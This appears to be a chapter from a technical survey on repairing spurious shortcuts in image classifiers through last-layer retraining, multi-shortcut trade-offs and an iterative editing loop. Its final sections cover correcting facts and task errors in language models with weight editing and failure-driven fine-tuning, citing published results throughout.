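Balancing the data is not always enough. Balanced but reused training images accounted for most of the gain in the table on CelebA, but balanced, reused comments accounted for only 2.4 of the 14.5 points on CivilComments. Fresh comments are therefore worth the extra effort on CivilComments.

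### Tests beyond the discovered failure

Testing a bird classifier on the four Waterbirds groups checks only the shortcut that its owner balanced. Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted the last layer of networks trained on ImageNet, where nobody had planted the shortcuts. They used ImageNet-9, a version with nine broad classes and 45,000 training images. For comparison, they fitted one last layer on the ordinary images. With that layer, the network was about 6 points more accurate when the objects were on black than on random backgrounds, which suggests that it had good features for the objects but the background interfered.

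They then refitted the last layer on images that combined objects with random backgrounds. Accuracy rose on new images of this kind. It also rose on objects against black backgrounds or paintings, though the refit had used neither. When they swapped the background of a test image for one of seven others, the prediction stayed the same 92.4% of the time, up from 87.5%. Adding ordinary images to the refit kept accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged.

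The model still relied somewhat on the background. On images with random backgrounds, it chose the background's class 11.2% of the time, down from 14.8% before retraining. On ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as drawings, toys and other renditions, the gain was small even with all 45,000 images. This is expected, since those pictures differ from photographs in much more than their backgrounds.

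Their other experiment concerned texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people tend to use shape, so a network may call a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict. Stylised ImageNet repaints each photograph in the style of an artwork, which makes texture useless as a clue. The table compares refitting the last layer on these images with training a whole ResNet-50 on them.

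| What was trained, and on which images | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Last layer, stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Last layer, ordinary and stylised | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network, ordinary and stylised | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
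| Whole network, stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Refitting on stylised images alone raised the shape bias by 12.6 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 10.9 points, which is a poor trade-off. Refitting on both stylised and ordinary images lowered accuracy much less and did nearly as well as training the whole network on both, except on corrupted images. No refit came close to a shape bias of 81.4%. The features of an ordinary network evidently contain some information about shape, but not enough for a last layer to rely mostly on it.

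### The objection from medical images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on the skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. They needed malignant lesions with patches for the held-out and test sets, so they pasted patches onto images of malignant lesions.

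| Group | Accuracy before refitting | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, originally the worst group, rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But the lowest group accuracy in their table rose only to 77.7%, because accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell sharply.

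Le and colleagues' main objection is that the repaired model remains open to the shortcut. They mapped which parts of an image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, and the refit gave the patch-only ones zero weight. But it kept some features that responded to the lesion when it was alone and switched to the patch when one was present.

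These maps are weak evidence about the model's answers, since they show where a feature responds, not how much the final score depends on it. A last layer can sometimes cancel a shortcut. If one feature measures lesion plus patch and another measures patch alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves the lesion. But this fails if a feature stops responding to the lesion when a patch appears, so the concern is real. Le and colleagues warn that the maps may be inaccurate and that the finding may not extend to other datasets.

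The original model more likely missed malignant lesions because of class imbalance than because of the patch, since only 12% of the training images were malignant. If the patch had been the cause, pasting one on should have made the model miss more of them, but it did about equally well with and without a patch. Among lesions without a patch, the refit raised accuracy by 21 points on malignant cases and lowered it by 17 on benign ones, so the average accuracy of the two classes rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Lowering the threshold for answering "malignant" would have a similar effect.

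After refitting, the model also did better with a patch than without one in both classes. A patch that pushed every answer towards "benign" would have hurt performance on malignant lesions. The new layer may have learned to recognise pasted patches, since every malignant image with a patch in the held-out and test sets had a pasted one. The 98.6% would then partly reflect a new shortcut. Pasting patches onto benign lesions as well would test this.

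The objection is right that a higher score on the original worst group does not show that the shortcut is gone. It is less clear that the shortcut caused the failure here. On Waterbirds, Le and colleagues reproduced the original result, and every group scored above 91% after the refit.

### Versions that need fewer group labels

Several methods avoid labelling the groups in the held-out set by guessing which images matter. Automatic feature reweighting, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes a held-out set with the same skew as the training data and gives image i a weight proportional to

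β · exp(−γ p).

Here p is the probability that the original model assigned to the correct label, β is one divided by the number of held-out images in the class, and γ sets how strongly a low p raises the weight. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.10 counts 30 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.95. Images with low p often come from the rare groups, so the weights partly balance the groups.

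LaBonte and colleagues' method SELF instead fine-tunes the last layer on the held-out images where the final model and an early-stopped copy of it disagree most. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduces EVaLS, which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss images in each class. EVaLS also chooses its settings without group labels. It uses the model's own predictions to split the remaining held-out images into sets that differ in how the shortcut is linked to the label, then keeps the settings whose worst result across these sets is best.

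The table compares worst-group accuracy. Ghaznavi and colleagues took many of the figures from earlier papers, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Group labels needed for | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% | 64.8% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Refitting and settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
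| SELF | Settings | 91.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 70.7% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Settings | 90.4% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 73.4% |
| EVaLS | Nothing | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% | Not suited |

EVaLS comes within 5 points of the fully labelled method on Waterbirds and CelebA, but it does not suit MultiNLI because it could not find useful sets there. For two of MultiNLI's three classes, the sets' shares of rare groups differed by less than 2 points, compared with an average of 28.7 points on the datasets with strong shortcuts.

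*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), a later method, looks for the shortcut inside the features. It collects held-out images that the model labels "waterbird", some rightly and some wrongly, and searches for a small set of directions in the feature space that alone make the last layer answer "waterbird" for both kinds. If landbirds over water are among the errors, those directions should describe water. The method then refits the last layer to minimise λ times its loss on the full features divided by its loss on the part that lies along those directions, where λ is a hyperparameter. This favours a layer that classifies the images well from the full features but poorly from the suspected shortcut alone.

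This method reached 90.8% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, 83.4% on CelebA and 74.3% on MultiNLI, with no group labels at any stage. It is not entirely clear why it works. The model may also mistake a landbird for a waterbird because it looks like one, in which case the shared directions describe plumage. Zheng and colleagues also found that random directions helped, so part of the gain does not depend on finding the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the method barely helped when they searched the training images, because the model got most of those right.

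### Class imbalance

Balancing only the classes is the simplest way to avoid group labels, and how well it works depends on the held-out set. When Zheng and colleagues ran deep feature reweighting with class labels instead of group labels, it reached 90.3% on Waterbirds but only 72.2% on CelebA, where Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% with group labels. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. The CelebA validation set is as skewed as the training data, and balancing its classes raises the share of blond men only from about 1% to about 3%.

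The owner must also decide whether to discard images of the common class or give more weight to the rare one. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed this for a last layer with fewer features than held-out images, assuming that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution. Let π be the rare class's share of the images, r = (1 − π)/π the ratio of common to rare images, and δ the number of features divided by the number of images. For the squared loss, the weight on the rare class that minimises the worst class's error is

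w = r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ).

The usual choice is w = r, which is best only when images vastly outnumber features. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, r is 4 and the formula gives a weight of 7. Solving Stromberg and colleagues' equations for the example they plot gives a worst-class error of 5.51% with a weight of 7 and 5.65% with a weight of 4, a difference of 0.14 percentage points, though they describe the gain over the usual weight as strong. Discarding common images gives 9.1%, and making no correction gives 9.4%. In this example, keeping all the images matters far more than the exact weight.

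Kirichenko and colleagues found the opposite on CelebA. When they drew held-out images from each group with equal probability, which amounts to weighting, worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 88.3% for discarding images. Weighting may not explain the whole gap, because the weighted version also used a short run of gradient descent instead of the penalised regression. But the theory also suggests a problem with weighting itself, since no weight can equalise the errors unless δ is smaller than 2π. If the same limit applies to groups, a group that makes up 1% of the data needs more than 100,000 held-out images when there are 2,048 features, several times the size of CelebA's validation set. Stromberg and colleagues use a smaller effective number of features for real networks, which would lower that figure. With a very rare group, discarding images and averaging over several samples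 is the safer choice.

Balancing may still leave a gap in accuracy between groups. Zhang reports that the features of rare groups consistently spread out more along their main direction than those of common groups. A linear boundary would then tend to misclassify a larger share of a rare group, even when all groups count equally.

### Large pretrained models

Retraining the last layer can still help models pretrained on more data, but the evidence on large models is limited. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. Its shape bias rose from 36% to 39.9% and its accuracy on corrupted images from 49.7% to 52.0%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-R did not improve. Zheng and colleagues report that their method also works on a vision transformer.

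Models that give written answers to questions about images are a harder case. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that they are not pretrained to predict one label for one task, and that nobody could annotate every shortcut in data collected from the web. Without labels and shortcut annotations, there are no groups to balance in step 3 of the recipe. An owner can still fit a new classifier on such a model's features for a single task, such as sorting birds. That would repair the classifier but not change the model's written answers.

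### Signs that the features need retraining

As with a linear probe, the clearest sign that the features are inadequate is accuracy well below that of a network trained without the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that the colour predicted the label. When the colour matched the label 95% of the time, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained on data with no such link. When the colour always matched the label, refitting raised it from 0% to 77.3%, and closing the remaining 17-point gap would need better features.

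Retraining only the last layer is also likely to work poorly when the network was trained from scratch on little data. Without ImageNet pretraining, it reached only 53.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 85.0% on CelebA, which has far more training images.

The owner should also compare the refit with moving the old model's decision threshold. If the two do about equally well, as the skin-lesion figures suggest they might, the refit has shifted errors from one class to another without making better use of the core feature. If editing the shortcut in an image still changes the refitted model's margin, the last layer could not separate the shortcut from the features it needs.

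A low score can also mean that the held-out set is too small. Refitting the last layer on half of the held-out images and then on all of them tests for this. If accuracy is higher with all of them, more held-out images may be enough.

A small balanced set is enough to refit the last layer, but retraining the features takes a much larger set of images in which the shortcut fails. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds validation images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%. Fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained network on the same images reached 89.3%, still below the 92.9% from refitting only the last layer of a network trained on the full, skewed data.

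## When fixing one shortcut makes another worse

Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut, so tests on it cannot show how a repair affects a model's reliance on other shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built tests with several shortcuts. They found that many repairs that helped with one shortcut made the model do worse where another was misleading.

### Two tests with several shortcuts

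Each image in the UrbanCars dataset has a car in the centre, a scene behind it and an object to its right, such as a stop sign or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background matches the type of car in 95% of images, and so does the object, independently of the background. Both match in 90.25% of images, only the object in 4.75%, only the background in another 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%. Each class has 4,000 training images, so the rarest combination has ten per class.

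Li and colleagues measure accuracy on the training mix and subtract it from accuracy on three kinds of test image: those where only the background misleads, only the object misleads, or both do. Each difference is called a gap, and the ideal gap is 0. Worst-group accuracy would usually reflect only the images where both shortcuts mislead, so it would miss a loss on the other two kinds.

Li and colleagues' second test uses ImageNet, where the shortcuts were not added deliberately. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but the validation photographs do not. When the team put a similar watermark on every validation image, ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Some of that fall may have happened because the watermark obscures the object, since the average probability of "carton"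 rose by only 7.6 points. CLIP also did 12 to 16 points better on cartons with the watermark, and one of the large web collections used to train such models contains watermarked cartons too.

### Which repairs widened which gap

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on UrbanCars. Some of the repairs used labels for one shortcut, and some for both.

| Repair | Shortcut labels used in training | Accuracy on training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
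|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
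| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for one pass | None | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for two passes | None | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Every repair that used labels for only one shortcut narrowed that shortcut's gap and widened the other shortcut's gap. For example, subsampling by object widened the background gap from 15 points to 60. Even so, accuracy where both shortcuts mislead rose in every case from the 28.4% seen after ordinary training.

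Just Train Twice has the same problem, though it uses no shortcut labels in training. Which gap it widens depends on how long the first network trains. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions agree with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6% of the time, so its errors are mostly images with a misleading background. After the second pass, the network relies on the two about equally. Its errors then reflect the object shortcut more than before, and the repair widens the background gap.

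The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues report that every existing method they tried there amplified at least one shortcut, but they count any increase as amplification. Training on images with random watermarks counts as amplifying the background shortcut because the background gap rose from 5.19 to 5.34 points. The carton class has only 50 validation images, so a rise in the carton gap from 30 to 32 points is a difference of one image. Some UrbanCars cases are marginal too, but the changes in the table are far too large to be noise.

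Models with different pretraining differed more. A vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion images, with only its last layer fitted to ImageNet, lost 20 points on drawings and other renditions of familiar objects, while one trained on ImageNet alone lost 50. But the pretrained model's background gap was nearly twice as large, at 10.4 points against 5.4. The models differ in more than their shortcuts, so the comparison shows only that more data does not improve every measure.

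### One last layer for each shortcut

Li and colleagues' own repair, Last Layer Ensemble, requires knowing the types of shortcut but uses no shortcut labels in training. For ImageNet, they edited images in three ways, to target watermarks, texture and backgrounds. They trained a separate last layer on each kind of edited image and another on the unedited images, all using the same feature extractor. Another classifier predicts which kind of image the input is and weights the last layers accordingly.

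The ensemble uses a separate layer for each kind of edit because one edit can interfere with another. For instance, changing a photograph's texture can make its watermark more conspicuous. On ImageNet, the ensemble cut the accuracy lost to watermarks from 25.4 points to 6.2 and improved every other measure of shortcut reliance, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.14 points.

Nearly all of the benefit against watermarks came from the watermark edits. A last layer trained on those edits alone lost only 5.8 points to watermarks, but it relied on texture and background about as much as before. Training on texture edits or background edits alone left the watermark loss at 25 to 26 points. A single last layer trained on all the edited images lost 6.7 points to watermarks and beat ordinary training on every measure of shortcut reliance. An ensemble of separate layers helped further with stylised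 images and the carton class. However, the ensemble's layer for unedited images presumably still uses the shortcuts, so the repair depends on the extra classifier recognising when a shortcut has changed.

### The additive rule

Alavi explains the effect with the same toy model that weights each feature by its log-odds. Call that weight the feature's strength. To cover a shortcut is to vary it independently of the label in the repair data, which reduces its strength to zero and, in this model, leaves the other strengths alone. For images in which the core feature is readable, the model is right when

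core + shortcuts that agree with the label − shortcuts that disagree > 0,

where only the uncovered shortcuts count. Suppose the core has strength 2, the background 3 and the watermark 1.5. These correspond to features that agree with the label 88%, 95% and 82% of the time. Each cell gives the sum for one group, and a negative sum means that the model gets the group wrong.

| Shortcuts covered | Both agree | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Both mislead |
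|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Watermark | 5 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Background | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Before any repair, the model classifies birds on a misleading background correctly only because the bird and watermark together outweigh the background. Covering the watermark lowers the sum of the three contributions from 0.5 to −1, so the model misclassifies these birds. Covering the background instead lets the model classify every group correctly, although it still uses the watermark.

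The worst group is always the one where every uncovered shortcut misleads. Its sum is the core's strength minus the strengths of those shortcuts, so covering another shortcut can only raise the worst group's sum. But in a group where that shortcut agreed with the label, covering it lowers the sum by the shortcut's strength. The model's predictions for that group go from right to wrong if the sum was positive but no larger than that strength.

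A repair can therefore stop before covering every shortcut, once the core is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined. Covering the strongest shortcuts first takes the fewest steps. In the example, covering the watermark alone raises the worst sum from −2.5 to −1, but the model still misclassifies that group and now misclassifies a second one. Worst-group accuracy would be zero both before and after, so it wouldn't show the new failure.

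Under this rule, a gap can widen even though the model relies on the remaining shortcut exactly as much as before. But real networks sometimes rely on it more. In the cat and dog run, a striped pattern had almost no effect until a repair covered the other shortcuts, when the network evidently began to use the pattern. CutMix, a standard training method that pastes part of one image into another, is another exception. On UrbanCars, it widened the background gap to 45 points and also lowered accuracy to about 10% on images where both shortcuts mislead. Losing a helpful shortcut cannot explain that drop.

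The rule also assumes that the shortcuts vary independently among examples with the same label. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a repair for several shortcuts in transformers, speculates that a weak shortcut may make a model rely less on a strong one, so that performance falls between the levels seen with each shortcut alone. It leaves the interaction as an open question.

### Tests of the rule

Alavi tested the rule on Waterbirds photographs with a watermark as a second shortcut. Ordinary training gave 91.9% accuracy where only the background was misleading, 97.3% where only the watermark was, and 66.5% where both were. Covering the background lowered accuracy on the watermark group by 3.8 points, to 93.5%, and covering the watermark lowered accuracy on the background group by 5.7 points, to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose, to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark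 covered and 98.2% with both covered. The losses are only a few points because some photographs show the bird more clearly than others, and covering a shortcut caused errors only on those the model had needed it to classify correctly.

Alavi ran a larger test on cat and dog photographs with four shortcuts, covering every combination of them and testing every combination of misleading ones. When the newly covered shortcut had agreed with the label and an uncovered one was misleading, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the direction the rule predicts.

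One prediction was that covering another shortcut would not affect groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered already, but these groups lost 8.5 points. The animals in those photographs were hard to recognise, and the model had been relying on the helpful shortcuts to get the right answer.

The rule also explains the 42.4-point loss in the test with eight shortcuts, where a repair covered only four. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups where only uncovered shortcuts were misleading, and rose in none. This is strong evidence that training a network to ignore some shortcuts does not teach it to ignore shortcuts in general. Covering all eight brought worst-group accuracy to about 70%, close to what a model can achieve using the animals alone.

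### The repair loop

A repair that covers one shortcut may expose another, so Alavi repeats the search after each repair:

1. Train the model in the ordinary way.
2. Propose edits that might change a shortcut, either from a list or from descriptions of the model's mistakes, and discard edited images that fail an automatic check.
3. Measure how far each type of edit moves the model's margin, and keep the types that move it significantly more than control edits do.
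4. Audit 50 accepted edits of each remaining type, and drop the type if its false-accept rate could exceed 15%.
5. Retrain the model on images with all the surviving edits, including those from earlier rounds.
6. Repeat from step 2, and stop when no new edit beats a placebo.

The search should find the strongest shortcuts first. In one Waterbirds run, it found the watermark only in the second round, after the first round had covered the background.

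On Waterbirds with a watermark, worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit. Without the audit, images with the wrong bird entered the training data and worst-group accuracy fell to 85.6%. Choosing edits at random gave 76.3%. The next table shows Alavi's results on UrbanCars.

| Repair | Accuracy on training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 |
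| Just Train Twice | 92.2% | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 |
| Group DRO, both shortcuts labelled | 95.0% | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 |
| Last-layer retraining, both shortcuts labelled | 94.2% | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 |
| Loop with exact edits | 97.3% | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| Loop with generated edits, one discovery run | Within about 1 point of ordinary training | −12.1 | −2.8 | −22.6 |

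With exact edits, the loop nearly closed all three gaps and lost little accuracy on the training mix. But the loop had access to the operations used to build the benchmark, and Alavi did not tune the competing methods. Just Train Twice, for example, scored 80.6% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 86.7% in its original paper. The comparison also leaves out Last Layer Ensemble.

With generated edits, the background gap grew from 8.3 to 12.1 points while the object gap nearly closed, which is the problem the loop was meant to prevent. The instructions mostly concerned the background, but repainting it also replaced the object. Accepted edits changed the object about 70% of the time and the type of background only 28% to 43% of the time. The repair therefore covered the object better than the background, and the additive rule predicts that such uneven coverage widens the background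 gap.

ShortcutProbe, which refits the last layer without an editor, had higher worst-group accuracy than the generated edits on Waterbirds (85.6% against 80.0%), UrbanCars (88.5% against 72.0%) and CelebA (82.4% against 42.8%). The generated edits did better on both versions of Spawrious. On CelebA, where the generator could not change a person's gender cleanly, the editing loop did slightly worse than ordinary training. A model owner without a reliable editor should probably try refitting the last layer first.

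Alavi, the sole author of the preprint, discloses using AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs, design the experiments and write the code. The additive rule is easy to check because it follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines when the features are independent. The measured figures warrant more caution until another group repeats them. Li and colleagues had already measured the basic effect, so the evidence for it does not depend on the preprint.

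### The price in average accuracy

In the worked example, the model classified every group correctly once the background was covered, but the groups contain only the 88% of images where the core feature points to the correct label. In the rest, the shortcuts often give the right answer, and a repair loses those correct answers.

On data like the training set, the original model in the example is right 96.6% of the time. Covering the watermark lowers this to 95.3%, and covering the background lowers it to 88.1%. With the background covered, the model follows the core feature, so its accuracy stays at 88.1% however often the background matches the label. The original model does worse as the background becomes less reliable, and the two are equally accurate when the background matches the label in 62% of images. Above that rate, the original model makes fewer errors overall.

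In experiments, the loss in accuracy varies with how well the network can detect the core feature. On Waterbirds, where a pre-trained network can usually detect the bird easily, the loop with exact edits changed average accuracy from 98.0% to 97.9%. On the cat and dog photographs with four shortcuts, accuracy on data like the training set fell from 99.2% to 73.4%. Alavi cites a 2021 result by Khani and Liang that removing a spurious feature in regression can reduce accuracy and affect some groups much more than others.

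Whether a shortcut is worth keeping depends on where its link to the label comes from. A link created by data collection, such as a photographer's signature, will probably be useless on other data, even if it predicts the label perfectly in the training set. For this reason, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it counts as spurious. A link that exists in the world, such as the one between gulls and water, can be worth keeping if the model will run in similar places and errors on rare groups are no more harmful than other errors. In medicine, errors on rare groups are often more harmful, so it may be worth removing the shortcut even if average performance drops.

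### Reporting every group

An owner should report accuracy and the number of test images for each combination of label and shortcuts, before and after the repair, because small accuracy gaps alone can make a bad repair look good. On UrbanCars, subsampling with labels for both shortcuts had small gaps, but it kept only about 80 of the 8,000 training images, and its accuracy on the training mix was just 71.1%. It improved on the unrepaired model only where both shortcuts were misleading. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 66.4% where only the background was misleading, and from 86.4% to 70.8% where only the object was.

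Some combinations of shortcuts will appear in too few natural images to test. If exact edits are available, the owner can measure how much each edit alone moves an image's margin and add up the effects. In Alavi's test with four shortcuts, these sums predicted accuracy on groups with several misleading shortcuts almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The test used artificial shortcuts drawn by a program, so an owner with natural photographs should check the predictions on a few real combinations.

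## Correcting facts and task errors in language models

A language model can get a fact wrong, fail on one type of question, agree with its users too readily or call a tool it does not need. Its owner can edit the weights that produce the fact, train on failures that testers found, write the correction as an instruction, or change what training rewards. Each of these repairs needs its own test of how far its effects extend, because a text question has no background to swap, as an image does.

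### Editing a single fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents ROME, a method that can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". ROME reuses the rank-one update from Bau's earlier work on image generators. The key is the input to one weight matrix in a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several short texts that contain the name. The value can't be copied from a second image, as it was in that work, so a gradient search finds the output that makes "Rome" a likely continuation.

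MEMIT, the same group's next method, edits thousands of facts at once by fitting the old and new associations together. Let K₁ hold the new keys, R the changes in output that they need, and C₀ the statistics of the ordinary keys. Then

W′ = W + R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

For a single fact with key k, MEMIT's edit is ROME's edit multiplied by s / (1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. A key that ordinary text rarely produces has a large s and gets nearly the whole correction, while a common key gets much less. MEMIT also spreads the correction over several layers. It has been used to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

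Meng and colleagues tested ROME on the edited sentence, on paraphrases and on similar subjects whose answers should not change, such as other landmarks in Paris. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for every edited sentence and about 96% of paraphrases. The old answer was still more probable for about 75% of the similar subjects, compared with 78% before the edit and 40% after fine-tuning. These tests only compare the probabilities of two given answers, so they are easier to pass than a test in which the model must write the right answer.

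Gu and colleagues use a related idea to correct single tokens in code. Their program ranks neurons by how much they contributed to the wrong token. It computes the direction from the model's internal representation of the wrong token to that of the right one, and adds a multiple of it to a neuron's weights. The program uses a simulation to choose the neuron, because the one that contributed most to an error is not always the best one to change. If the right token still does not rank first after a set number of patches, the program restores the original weights. The direction depends only on the two tokens, so a patched neuron will tend to make the new token more likely wherever the neuron is active.

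### Facts that depend on the edited one

If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model's answer about which country the tower is in should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) presents 5,000 edits with tests of such consequences. An edit that gives a person a new mother should change the model's answer about the person's maternal grandfather, including when the question uses another name for the person. It should not change the answer about the person's date of birth. The editing methods often failed to make the related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

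Questions that take several steps are harder still. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions such as who is married to the British prime minister, after an edit has changed who the model names as prime minister. After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J recalled more than 90% of the edited facts but answered only about 8% of the multi-step questions correctly. It had answered about 43% correctly with the old facts before the edits, so weakness at multi-step questions cannot be the whole explanation. Zhong and colleagues got much better results by keeping the edited facts in a list outside the model. The model splits the question into steps, and their program checks each step against the list.

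These failures may arise because the new fact appears when the subject's name produces the edited key. A question about which tower stands in Rome does not contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so the edit has little chance to take effect. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in one direction and that the reverse needs a second edit. In a multi-step question, the intermediate name may also emerge only in layers after the edited one, too late to trigger the edit.

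Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, ask what a consistent edit would require. This is difficult partly because many consequences of a fact are only probable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people born in Paris speak French and 5% of people born elsewhere do. If an edit should make the model 95% sure that someone was born in Paris, the probability it gives to that person speaking French should become 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 86%. A consistent edit would correctly adjust every fact that depends on the birthplace. It would also require deciding how far to trust the new fact over everything else in the training data.

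Nobody can label all those probabilities for the real world, so Hase and colleagues built a partly artificial set of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and calculated exactly what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe about them. A language model trained on these facts and then edited fell short of that standard. The ripple tests can show little about such probabilities, since they mostly cover consequences that follow with certainty.

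### Edits under realistic use

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their answers to questions from ordinary question-answering datasets, then tested them under conditions closer to real use. Edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. One important cause of the gap was teacher forcing, a common testing method that feeds the model the earlier words of the correct answer while it produces the later ones. If the answer is "Akshata Murty", a model that would have started with another name still receives "Akshata" and only has to supply "Murty". When the researchers applied edits one after another, as an owner correcting errors over months would, the methods failed drastically after only 1,000 edits.

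On this evidence, as in the *ReasonEdit* tests on image questions, editing a model's weights usually fixes little beyond the specific error. Where the system allows it, the model's owner would do better to supply the fact in the prompt or look it up in a list.

### Training on failures that testers find

Many errors cannot be traced to a single fact. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces AdaTest, the text forerunner of AdaVision, for such errors. A user gives AdaTest a topic and a few test sentences, and a large language model writes similar ones. As in AdaVision, the failures the user marks guide the next batch.

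Once a topic has enough failures, the owner fine-tunes the model on them and tests it again for new shortcuts. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on many sentences like "not bad at all", all labelled positive, might start to treat "not" as praise. Across eight tasks, Ribeiro and Lundberg report that users were five to ten times more effective at finding failures than with earlier methods, and could fix them without adding new ones, as far as their own testing showed.

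*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a search program instead of a user to find failures. The program starts from questions in five public benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 writes new ones, some on new topics and others close variants of earlier questions. The program spends more effort where the model being tested fails often, and it can search the web and run Python code to establish the correct answer.

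Huang and colleagues trained the model on a mix of questions it had failed and questions it had answered correctly, to keep it from forgetting what it could do. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy on failure-prone questions rose as the training set grew to about 150 to 200 examples, then fell slightly with larger sets. Those examples include the correctly answered questions, so the best results needed fewer than 200 failures. They suspect that larger sets repeat the same narrow failures and that the model learns patterns specific to them.

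They did not show that the failures used for testing were independent of the ones used for training. Both came from the same search over the same five benchmarks, and they describe no step to keep variants of one question in the same set. The program deliberately writes variants, for example by substituting one name for another, so the model could have trained on one version of a question and been tested on another. The original model also got most of the test questions wrong, so its score had little room to fall. A cleaner test would hold out whole failure modes and compare the result with training on the same number of ordinary questions. The evidence on regressions is better, since scores stayed stable on a random sample of unused benchmark questions.

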